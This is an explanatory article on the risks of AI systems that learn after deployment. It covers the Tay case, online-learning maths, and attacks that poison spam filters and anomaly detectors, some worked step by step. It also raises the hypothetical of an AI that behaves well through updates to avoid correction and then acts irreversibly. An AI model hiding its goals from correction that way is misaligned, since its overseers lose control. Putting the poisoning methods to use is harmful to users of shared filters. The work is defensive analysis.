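# Risks of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

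## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Many AI systems learn only before their release, and the released version stays the same until a new one replaces it. Others keep changing while people use them, such as a spam filter that adjusts to the messages its users report or a chatbot that keeps notes on the people it talks to. Continual learning means any lasting change in how a deployed system behaves that comes from its own experience. The change may be in the system's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output, or in notes that it saves and reads later.

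An early and well-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft built it to write like a 19-year-old American woman, partly for entertainment and partly for research on conversational language, and meant it to improve with use. The company's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Within hours, users had gotten Tay to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust. Many of these users had been recruited from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

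Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Its press statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, described an effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not explain what the oversight was, as Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, and Microsoft never published the mechanism.

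It is therefore uncertain how much of Tay's behaviour was learning. Tay produced many of the worst tweets when a user typed "repeat after me" and it repeated whatever followed. Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) described a bot that "parroted" its users' comments, which a program with no capacity to learn could also do. Repetition does not explain other tweets, such as Tay's answer "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Both BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* and the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) concluded that Tay had absorbed its users' language and begun to produce it without prompting. Both conclusions rested on outside observation, though, and an unprompted insult could also have come from the text on which Microsoft trained Tay before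 the launch, since a program that recombines phrases can produce something vile by chance.

The repair Microsoft needed to make depended on the answer. If users had only exploited an echo command, Microsoft could have deleted the command and put the same bot back online. If Tay's own language had changed, deleting the command would not have fixed it, and the company would have needed an earlier copy of the system. Microsoft's similar Chinese bot, XiaoIce, was talking with 15 million people on the social network Weibo, and Vanian attributed its better behavior to the censored web around it. That suggests that a bot's surroundings mattered a great deal, but it does not show whether Tay had learned slurs or only repeated them, because a censored web gives a bot fewer slurs to learn and fewer to repeat.

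### The update rule

If Tay did learn from conversations as they came in, it was an instance of online learning, which means updating a system repeatedly from data that arrive while it is in use. The standard form of a single update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t))

Here t counts the updates, and θ(t) stands for all of the system's weights just before update t. x(t) is the input that has just arrived, such as an email, and y(t) is the answer the system should have given, such as "spam". That answer usually comes from a person's click or a later event. The loss, ℓ, is a number that grows as the system's output gets further from y(t). Its gradient, ∇ℓ, gives for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on this one example. The learning rate, η, is a small positive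 number that sets the size of the step.

A simple spam filter might have a single weight, attached to the word "invoice". The weight starts at 0, so the filter gives any email containing the word a 50 per cent chance of being spam. A user reports such an email as spam. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the right answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate email, so here it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.05, and the filter's estimate for the next such email rises to just over 51 per cent. A second user then marks an email containing the same word as legitimate. The gradient is about 0.51, and the weight falls back almost exactly to 0.

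The rule has no term for who clicked or why, so an honest report and a malicious one change the weight by the same amount. Raising η helps the filter catch up with a new kind of spam, but it also makes each false report count for more. Because each update starts from the result of the last one, users are dealing with θ(t), which reflects all the updates made since the developer tested θ(0).

Operators often collect an hour's or a day's worth of live data, average the gradient over the whole batch, and replace the old version with the retrained one. The maker of the coding assistant Cursor, for instance, trains on its users' reactions this way. Frequent retraining follows the same rule with a delay, which gives people time to inspect the data and test the new version before users get it. How much protection the delay provides depends on whether anyone does these checks.

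### Where the experience is kept

Experience can change more than a system's weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into a frozen level and three levels of learning, according to what changes and how long the change lasts.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over | A model that treats every query separately |
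| Within a session | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes earlier messages into account |
| Through a memory store | Text or data that the system saves and rereads | Across sessions | Memory in a chatbot app, or an agent's file of saved skills |
| In the weights | The system's own parameters | Across sessions | A model that trains on each day's use |

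The same notation describes all four kinds of system. Let z(s,t) be the system's internal state after turn t of session s, including its weights, any saved memories and the conversation so far. The system draws its reply to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). After each turn, an update mechanism computes a new state from the input, the reply and any feedback. In a frozen system the state never changes, so the same input always produces the same distribution of replies. In the other three, the distribution for the same input can change over time or differ between users. Online learning is the special case in which the part of the state that changes is the weights, θ.

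Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it does not adapt even from one message to the next. They note that current models lose both accuracy and safety behaviour over very long conversations, which is a real problem. But for someone who has to approve a deployment, it is more useful to draw the line at the end of the session. If the system carries nothing over, the next user starts with the version the developer tested, and the system counts as frozen for practical purposes.

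People disagree about whether a memory store counts as learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, reserves the word for changes in the weights. It compares a chatbot with memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) similarly argues that the application puts summaries of old conversations in front of the model alongside the new prompt, so the model appears to adapt while staying the same. Both are right about the mechanism, but safety judgments should rest on p(· | z, x), and a saved note changes that distribution for as long as it stays in the store. The mechanism matters more when something has gone wrong, because a person can read and delete a note but can't do the same with a small shift spread over billions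 of weights.

Continual learning also differs from ordinary maintenance. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and one-off retraining started by a user, because neither is continuous or autonomous. The exclusion makes sense for a system like ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Those conversations can affect the weights, but only through a new version that OpenAI decides to release. Frequent retraining is harder to classify. A company that retrains a model every night and deploys the result automatically may call each new model a release, but no person has judged it, and the system adapts to its experience about as autonomously as one that updates after every click. This counts as continual learning, while releasing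 a new model once a year after a full round of tests does not.

### Changed surroundings, changed behaviour

Engineers often use the word "drift" for two separate problems. One is environment change, in which a system's data or surroundings change, for whatever reason. The other is behavioural drift, in which the system itself gradually comes to act differently from the version its developer tested. A frozen system is exposed only to environment change, and its errors increase because it doesn't adapt. A learning system is exposed to both problems, and environment change often causes behavioural drift because the system adjusts its behaviour in response to new data.

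Either problem can arise by accident or through poisoning, which means supplying data or feedback to change what a system learns. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) gives an example of accidental environment change, using five years of maintenance data from Bosch that covered 25 product configurations. When a new configuration enters production, a model that has learned to predict faults on the older ones receives unfamiliar readings, even though the model itself has not changed. Further learning fixes this, provided that the model does not get worse at predicting faults on the older products, a failure that researchers call forgetting. The methods that guarded against forgetting lowered cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included plain online learning.

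Accidental behavioural drift is familiar to people who use chatbots. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes how saved memories pile up until they make the answers worse, and recommends clearing them out regularly. This is one technology journalist's experience, not a measurement, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Memories of last year's project or an abandoned hobby continue to affect replies to unrelated questions.

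Poisoning starts as an environment change. Suppose a seller posts several hundred fake five-star reviews on a shopping site whose recommendation model retrains every Sunday. The reviews don't affect the model until it retrains, so an operator who notices them before then can protect it by deleting them. Poisoning that has already produced behavioural drift is harder to reverse. A spammer who opens hundreds of accounts and marks his own messages as legitimate from each of them can teach a shared filter to let those messages through to everybody, and closing the accounts afterwards does not restore the filter's weights. A spammer who only rewords his messages to get past the filter also changes its environment on purpose, but this is not poisoning, because he is not trying to change what the filter learns.

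A general-purpose model that keeps learning can become more dangerous through either honest use or deliberate attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a coding assistant helps a security researcher and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect. In the second, an attacker sends a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring, each of which makes the model slightly less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Their evidence that training can affect unrelated behaviour comes from developers' one-off training runs. In one of these runs, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. That result makes similar effects plausible in systems that learn after deployment, where no developer picks the examples, but it does not show how common they would be.

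### Which systems learn today

The clearest everyday case of a system that keeps learning is the recommendation feed. Transformer calls social media algorithms, which adapt to users' interests in real time, the only existing example of AI that learns continuously, though it qualifies this with "kind of". Industry has other examples. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature from MVTec, whose machine-vision software can adapt to changing production conditions. These systems all do narrow tasks, such as ranking posts or inspecting parts.

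Large public chatbots learn through memory stores. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so it can take in text written by people other than the user. Memories can also move between companies. In March 2026 Google launched a tool that imports a person's stored memories from other assistants into its chatbot, Gemini. Gaertner (2026) observes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that the transferred memories consist less of what the user said than of a system's interpretation of what the user meant.

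As of December 2026, the weights of these chatbots still appear to stay fixed after deployment. Transformer reported early in the year that a leading model's weights are frozen once it is in service, and that telling a chatbot it did well does not change them. The evidence that this still holds is indirect, since it comes from what researchers assume and not from recent statements by the laboratories. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used, and changes to the weights after deployment as still under research. The November paper *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) treats current models as static once their training ends, and describes its own method as new. The method trains an agent's weights on the day's interactions while its user is away. It beat agents that relied on memory alone at three model sizes, and its gains lasted from one day to the next, but the trial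 covered four days with one invented user and simulated services.

The gap between research and practice may close quickly. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that training can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept, and already treats memory and weight updates as two channels to develop together. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update themselves after release, argues that certification holds companies back more than computing power does. Between release and retirement, a model gathers benchmark results, a security review, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If those weights change, the operator is running a system that nobody has certified.

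## Deciding whether the system should learn after release

The operator of a tested system has three choices. It can freeze the system, leaving the released version unchanged. It can retrain at intervals, collecting data from use, training a new version and releasing it only after people have tested it. Or it can let the system learn continuously, in which case users deal with a version that nobody has fully tested. Freezing makes certification easiest. The case for learning is that a frozen system can become outdated as the world changes.

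### How a frozen system falls behind

A frozen system makes more mistakes as its inputs become less like the data it learned from, as with Bosch's new product configurations. For example, suppose a system gives one answer per round, a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance between its answer and the right one. The right answer is 0 for the first 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000. A frozen system that always answers 0 is perfect until the change but loses 5,000 in total. Any other fixed answer between 0 and 1 would also lose 5,000. A learner that starts at 0 and moves 0.01 towards the right answer after each round catches up within 100 rounds of the change and loses about 50 in total.

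The same speed helps an attacker. If the right answer is still 0, an attacker can move the learner all the way to 1 with 100 false examples in a row. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes the same trade-off between adapting quickly and resisting hostile data in another widely used algorithm.

How quickly a real system loses accuracy depends on its task. A model that reads printed postcodes may stay accurate for years, while a spam filter may lose accuracy sooner because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. An operator can measure this loss by scoring a frozen copy of the system every month on fresh, correctly labelled cases, and without that measurement can only guess whether the system needs to keep learning.

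### Fixed defences and the NIST proof

People who want to beat a frozen system also have plenty of time to try thousands of inputs, note which ones work, and reuse them for as long as that version stays in service. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to a language model, and an adversarial prompt is text written to get past them.

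Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev models a guardrail as a program that checks proofs. The full argument, in the preprint that Vassilev posted in 2025, runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
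2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompts, then, it is true that no program of length n or less outputs them.
3. Suppose the checker could prove this about some prompt. A search program could then go through all prompts and all proofs, find that prompt and output it.
4. The search program needs only about log n bits to store the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. It would have output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

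The checker therefore can't prove the statement, even though it is true. But the statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. Vassilev concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but this does not follow from the proof alone. A filter that rejected every prompt would let no attack through, so a theorem of this kind has to assume that the system also answers legitimate requests. For real models, which accept prompts of limited length, Vassilev also assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts.

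Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the proof does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. He advises developers to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one they find, and plan for quick recovery, until finding an exploit costs more than attackers can afford. The developer's own staff can do all of this without changing the model's weights, for example by releasing a newly tested filter every week. The proof does not cover systems that learn from their users, so it gives a reason to update defences regularly but no particular reason to do so by training on the public's data.

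### What a regret bound guarantees

The theory of online learning offers a guarantee that holds even if an opponent picks the data. It concerns regret, which is a learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single fixed choice on the same data. In the notation of the update rule, regret over T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t)) − min_θ Σ ℓ(θ, x(t), y(t))

where both sums run from t = 1 to t = T. The term after the minus sign is the loss of the best possible frozen system, chosen with hindsight. Low regret therefore means that the learner did nearly as well as the best frozen system would have done, or better.

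Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced the standard algorithm, online gradient descent. It is the update rule from the previous section with one addition: if a step takes the weights outside an allowed region, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest allowed point. Its regret depends on two quantities, which *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) defines. D is the diameter of the allowed region, meaning the greatest distance between two points in it, and G is the size of the largest gradient. Suppose the loss is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys in which the learner could get stuck. With a fixed learning rate of η = D/(G√T),

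Regret(T) ≤ DG√T

The proof tracks the distance between the learner's weights and the best fixed weights, θ*. *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss* (2022) reproduces the main inequality, which for a fixed learning rate limits the learner's excess loss in round t to

(‖θ(t) − θ*‖² − ‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2

When the learner does badly in a round, it therefore also moves closer to θ*, apart from a small extra term. When the rounds are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. A higher learning rate shrinks the D² term and enlarges the G² term. At η = D/(G√T) the two terms are equal and add up to DG√T. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a bound 1.5 times as large for a learning rate that falls over time, which the operator can use without knowing T in advance.

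With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is 0.01 and each of the bound's two terms is 50, so the total regret is at most 100, or 0.01 a round. Over a million rounds it is at most 1,000, or 0.001 a round, so the bound on average regret shrinks the longer the system runs.

The bound limits only the learner's total extra loss, and so the average. With D = G = 1, the learner can lose at most 1 more than the best fixed choice in any single round. A total of 100 therefore allows 100 of the worst possible rounds, if the learner matches the best fixed choice in the other 9,900. In a medical system, one of those 100 rounds could be a recommendation of a fatal dose, even though the average extra loss is low. Giving fatal errors a larger loss doesn't solve the problem, because G grows along with it. If the worst error counts 10,000 times as much, the bound rises from 100 to 1,000,000, which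 still allows 100 of the worst errors.

The comparison with a frozen system can also be too easy to pass. In the earlier example, the best fixed answer lost 5,000, so the learner could have lost 5,100 and still met the bound, far more than the 50 it actually lost. The theorem also covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to the neural networks behind chatbots and most recommendation feeds.

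### When no single decision matters much

A regret bound can't protect against one terrible decision. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers how to get AI systems to do what people want when no single decision can be terrible. He argues that continued training can then handle changes in the system's inputs. The system may behave badly for a while after a change, but its operators keep retraining it on new data until it adapts, and the total harm is small because each bad decision does little harm. The main remaining task is to find a good objective to train it on.

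Christiano makes this precise with two quantities, ρ and k. The largest difference a single decision can make is ρ. The delay in training is k, so the system that makes decision t + k has trained on all the data up to decision t. He wants the system's total result over T decisions to fall short of a perfectly aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. To show this, he scores each output by the value people could expect if the system gave that output and behaved perfectly from then on. The total shortfall is then the sum of the shortfalls from single decisions, and a regret bound limits that sum.

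The delay k also distinguishes continuous learning from retraining at intervals. A system that updates after every decision has k = 1, while one that makes 10,000 decisions a day and retrains every night has a k of about 10,000. Ignoring the constant, Christiano's bound is lower than the worst possible total, ρT, only when T exceeds k². For the nightly system, that means 100 million decisions, or about 27 years of operation. This is a worst-case figure, and a real system may adapt within days, but it shows that the delay that gives people time to test also weakens the theoretical guarantee.

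An operator can apply the argument by estimating ρk, the most damage the system could do before retraining corrects it. If a large retailer's system offers discounts of up to $5 and makes 10,000 discount decisions between updates, it can waste at most $50,000, which the retailer would survive. If a system controls a chemical plant, a single decision can cause an unacceptable loss.

The argument fails wherever an action is irreversible. Christiano rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late. An AI system with goals of its own might behave well through every update to avoid correction, until it had the chance to do something nobody could undo. Small decisions can also add up. Christiano points out that even if every big change took place in thousands of tiny steps, AI could still do great harm if people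 did not understand the steps.

His other assumptions are also demanding. The proof needs a perfect measure of each decision's value, and he concedes that nobody has one, partly because some results take years to appear. He expects something like the convex bound to hold for neural networks because the experiments he knows of broadly agree with it, but he can't prove it. Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate a research problem, so an operator that relies on the argument still has to show that its deployment is low-stakes.

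### Possible benefits for alignment

Continued learning may also make language-model agents easier to align. When developers see an agent misjudge a new kind of situation, they could correct it quickly with further training, which might be more reliable than adding an instruction. If an agent keeps its memories as readable text, monitors can inspect them along with its reasoning and actions. An honest agent could also give a fuller account of what it did last week, whereas current models have often lost their earlier reasoning by the time someone asks about it. Agents that learn on the job might also eventually do more of the research on AI safety.

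So far these benefits are mostly predictions. The extra visibility depends on the agent storing what it learns in a form that people can read. A method that teaches an agent new skills on the job may not teach it better values. Learning after release also means that developers can no longer make safety training the last thing that changes the weights, as they can with a frozen model, so later training could weaken it.

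### Opponents who react to the learner

Regret compares the learner's results with those of a fixed choice on the same data. This is fair when the learner's actions don't affect the data, as with the weather. But a spammer or a seller responds to what the learner does, so a different choice would have led to different data. Ordinary regret still tests the fixed choice on data shaped by the learner's actual choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that it loses much of its meaning in this case.

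They propose policy regret instead. Let a(t) be the learner's action in round t, and let f(t) be the loss in that round, which may depend on every action so far. Then

Policy regret(T) = Σ f(t)(a(1), …, a(t)) − min_a Σ f(t)(a, …, a)

For a learner that acts partly at random, the first sum is an average over its random choices. The second sum is what the learner would have lost if it had repeated the same action from the start and the opponent had reacted to those repeated actions.

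Ordinary regret can be zero while policy regret is very large. Suppose a learner picks its first action by tossing a coin between A and B. If it picks A, the opponent makes it lose 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses about 5,000 on average. Its ordinary regret is zero because both actions lead to the same loss within each round, but its policy regret is about 5,000 because always choosing B would have led to no loss. Every learner has some first action that it takes with positive probability, so an opponent can use this strategy against any learner. Arora and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary regret is meaningful only when the opponent does not adapt.

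An opponent can also exploit knowledge of the learning algorithm. EXP3 is a popular algorithm that chooses at random but favours actions that have worked well. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose that action next. EXP3's total loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while repeating any single action throughout would have led to a far smaller loss. Continuous learning therefore still leaves attackers a fixed target to study, because the update rule stays the same while the weights change.

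If the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m rounds, the learner can limit its policy regret by repeating each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and updating once on the average loss. If its ordinary regret over J updates is at most R(J), its policy regret is at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. With T = 10,000, R(J) = √J, an opponent who remembers one round and batches of 22 rounds, the bound is about 950, compared with 100 for ordinary regret. Batching slows learning considerably, but the bound gives a theoretical reason to use it when others are reacting to the system.

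### A seller and a learning buyer

Online advertising shows what an opponent can gain by reacting to a learning system. Advertisers often leave their bidding to software. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies how much a seller can earn from a buyer that is a no-regret learner, meaning its average regret shrinks towards zero. The paper cites evidence that most bidders on the search engine Bing behave roughly this way.

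In their example, an item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who keeps one fixed price can make at most $3,000 over 12,000 rounds. The item sells every time at 25 cents, half the time at 50 cents and a quarter of the time at $1, so all three prices bring in the same amount.

Now the seller gives the item away in 6,000 rounds and charges $1 in the other 6,000. The buyer can bid $1 or nothing, and learns the price only by bidding. For each of the three values, the buyer keeps a separate running total of its earnings from bidding and continues to bid while that total is positive.

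- **When the item is worth $1**, the buyer always bids, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- **When the item is worth 50 cents**, the buyer gains $750 in the free rounds. It then loses 50 cents on each purchase, so the $750 lasts until the very end and it bids throughout.
- **When the item is worth 25 cents**, the buyer also gains $750 in the free rounds, but it then loses 75 cents on each purchase. The $750 runs out around round 8,000, and it stops bidding.

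The seller earns $2,000 between rounds 6,001 and 8,000, when the buyer takes every item, and another $2,000 in the last 4,000 rounds, when the buyer takes half of them. The $4,000 total is a third more than the seller could earn with any fixed price. The buyer still has almost no regret, because for each value it does at least as well as it would by always bidding or never bidding.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more options can take nearly everything the items are worth to the buyer, which is $6,000 here. The method works against every "mean-based" learner, one that almost always picks the action with the best record so far. EXP3 and several other standard algorithms are mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers. A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth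 does better, but the seller still comes out ahead, earning $3,500 by accepting only bids of 50 cents for the first third of the rounds and then also accepting bids of 25 cents.

Learners can be exploited in similar ways outside auctions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what an opponent can win from a learner with what it could win by announcing its strategy to a player who then responds as well as possible. In one game the paper constructs, announcing a strategy wins nothing, but an opponent who plays one move for the first half of the rounds and another for the rest wins about 1 point a round from any mean-based learner.

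Some learners and situations give an opponent no lasting advantage. Deng and colleagues prove this for games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, and for games where the learner has only two actions. The two-action result does not protect the buyer in the pricing example, because the item's value to the buyer keeps changing, and making a choice for each value gives the buyer more than two possible strategies.

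The more general protection is low swap regret. A learner has low swap regret if it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it, for example by choosing B in every round in which it chose A. Hartline explains that such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it took each action. When it switches to a new action, it starts a fresh record, so old gains no longer hide its present losses. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can exploit it. In games with private information, such as the item's changing value, even low swap regret may not be enough. For these games, Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer that also checks whether it would have done better by acting as if the item were worth less to it. When the item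 is worth 50 cents, this buyer would find that it could have done better by following its bids for a 25-cent item, which stopped at round 8,000. Against this buyer, the seller can earn essentially no more than the $3,000 from the fixed price.

These protections work only in the long run. Hartline gives a game in which an opponent who announces a strategy wins nothing, but a clever opponent can still win 0.5 a round against a learner whose average swap regret is 0.005 a round. The results show that an operator can't take low regret as evidence that a system is hard to manipulate, but they don't show that freezing the system is safer. A frozen buyer that always bid $1 would pay $12,000 to a seller who noticed.

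### Comparing the three choices

Whether a system should keep learning after release depends on how fast the world changes, how much one decision matters, whether people can undo a mistake, and who supplies the data.

| | Freeze | Retrain at intervals | Learn continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow enough that the system stays accurate for its whole service life | Noticeable over weeks or months | Too fast for a full round of tests |
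| Stakes of one decision | Can be high, if tests cover the conditions of use | Moderate, or high with thorough tests of each version | Low |
| Reversibility | Some mistakes may be permanent | People can repair the harm done between releases | People can repair almost any mistake quickly and cheaply |
| Who supplies the data | Strangers, some of whom gain by misleading the system | A mixture of sources that staff can check before training | The operator's own instruments, or people with no reason to mislead it |

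The rows often favour different choices. A spam filter faces fast change, which favours continuous learning, but spammers supply much of its data. Its operator could retrain every few hours on reports from accounts with a long, honest history, and accept that some new spam gets through in the meantime. A machine that sorts parts in a factory can learn continuously with less risk, because its data come from the factory's own cameras and a wrongly sorted part can go back on the belt.

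Where a mistake could cause permanent harm, reversibility should outweigh the other three considerations, because no later update can repair the harm. If the system also works in a fast-changing setting, freezing it does not make it safe, since its performance will decline as conditions change. Its operator needs to retrain it often, with full tests each time, and have a person or a simpler system take over when conditions move beyond what the tests covered. An operator that can't provide these safeguards should not deploy the system for that task.

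## Estimating how far outsiders can push the learner

A system that learns from the public's data gives the public some control over how it behaves. How much control an attacker has depends on what they can do to the data, what they know about the system and how much of the data they supply.

Most outsiders can only add data. Anyone can send a message to a spam filter or a request to a web server, but few people can alter what others have sent. Some attackers can also choose labels, which are the answers the system learns to give. Spammers do this when they click "not spam" on their own messages. An attacker who has broken into the operator's data pipeline may be able to change the labels on everyone's data.

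Attackers also differ in how much they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the system's current weights. In a grey-box attack, they know only the weights it started with, for instance because the operator began with a public model. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider grey-box attacks more realistic for systems that learn on the operator's servers, where outsiders can't see the weights change. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, more cautiously assume that the attacker knows everything, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a system's workings secret. They add that someone who can watch the traffic a detector learns from can work out roughly what it has learned.

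The attacker's share of the data, written ν, is often the easiest of these for an operator to limit. Even a share of 1 per cent has been enough to ruin a spam filter.

### Poisoning a spam filter

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. That year, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how an attacker could make SpamBayes block legitimate email.

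SpamBayes learns a score for each word from emails that its users have already sorted. The score for a word w is

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the fraction of spam emails in the training data that contain w, and h(w) is the same fraction for legitimate emails. The score is near 0 if w is a sign of legitimate email and near 1 if it is a sign of spam. To classify a new email, the filter combines the scores of its most informative words and labels the email legitimate, unsure or spam.

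In a "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "plumbing" appears in 1 of the spam emails and 10 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is about 0.09. The attacker then sends 101 emails containing the word, and the users mark them all as spam. The score rises to 0.91, leaving aside a correction that SpamBayes makes for rare words. A more common word, found in 50 spam and 500 legitimate emails, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23, because far more legitimate emails contain it. The attack emails are correctly labeled as spam, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

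Nelson and colleagues tested this on about 92,000 emails, many of them from the energy company Enron. With 10,000 emails in the training data, about 100 attack emails made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate messages. A user would have to keep searching the junk folder or turn the filter off and receive all the spam.

An attacker can also block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues sent 300 of these emails to a filter trained on 5,000 others. When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target email, the attack still changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets.

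Attackers who can vote on messages can teach a filter to let spam through. *The War Against Spam*, an early account by Google staff Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail's filter keeps a record of how much spam each sender has sent, based partly on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Many users rarely or never click these buttons, and a spam campaign can change its content every hour, so the filter has to adapt quickly from a few examples. This gives each false vote more weight, as a high learning rate would.

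*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described bots that used large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, and reported that these votes let the spammers' own addresses keep sending for longer. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter in this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so this is a first-hand account, but he doesn't say how far the false votes moved the filter.

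Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user or IP address can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. The same advice applies to any system that learns from votes, including a chatbot trained on its users' ratings. These limits don't stop attackers from using more accounts. Bursztein describes a busy black market in accounts and addresses, which grew largely because so many companies impose such limits.

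### Moving a running average

Experiments like these show what particular attacks achieved, but a cleverer attack might achieve more. Kloft and Laskov worked out the most any attacker could achieve against one simple kind of detector, which looks for unusual web requests.

The detector turns each request into a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. It accepts any new point within a radius r of the centre, which is the average of past points, and raises an alarm about the rest. It keeps learning by including new points in the average. An attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request, A, that lies outside the radius, so they send harmless requests that lie just inside the edge, on the side nearest to A. Each one moves the centre slightly towards A, until A falls within the radius.

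Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards A, divided by r. If A starts four radii from the centre, the attack succeeds when D reaches 3. The attacker places each point at a distance r from the current centre, the furthest the detector will accept. If the average covers m points, including the new one, each new point moves the centre by r/m and raises D by 1/m.

Suppose that the detector starts with n honest points and never forgets anything. Then m is n + 1 for the first attack point, n + 2 for the second, and so on. After i attack points,

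D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n+k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n+k−1 and n+k, and these areas add up to ln(1 + i/n). The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with D. Nelson and Anthony Joseph, who both worked on the SpamBayes study, had already proved a bound of this kind in 2006.

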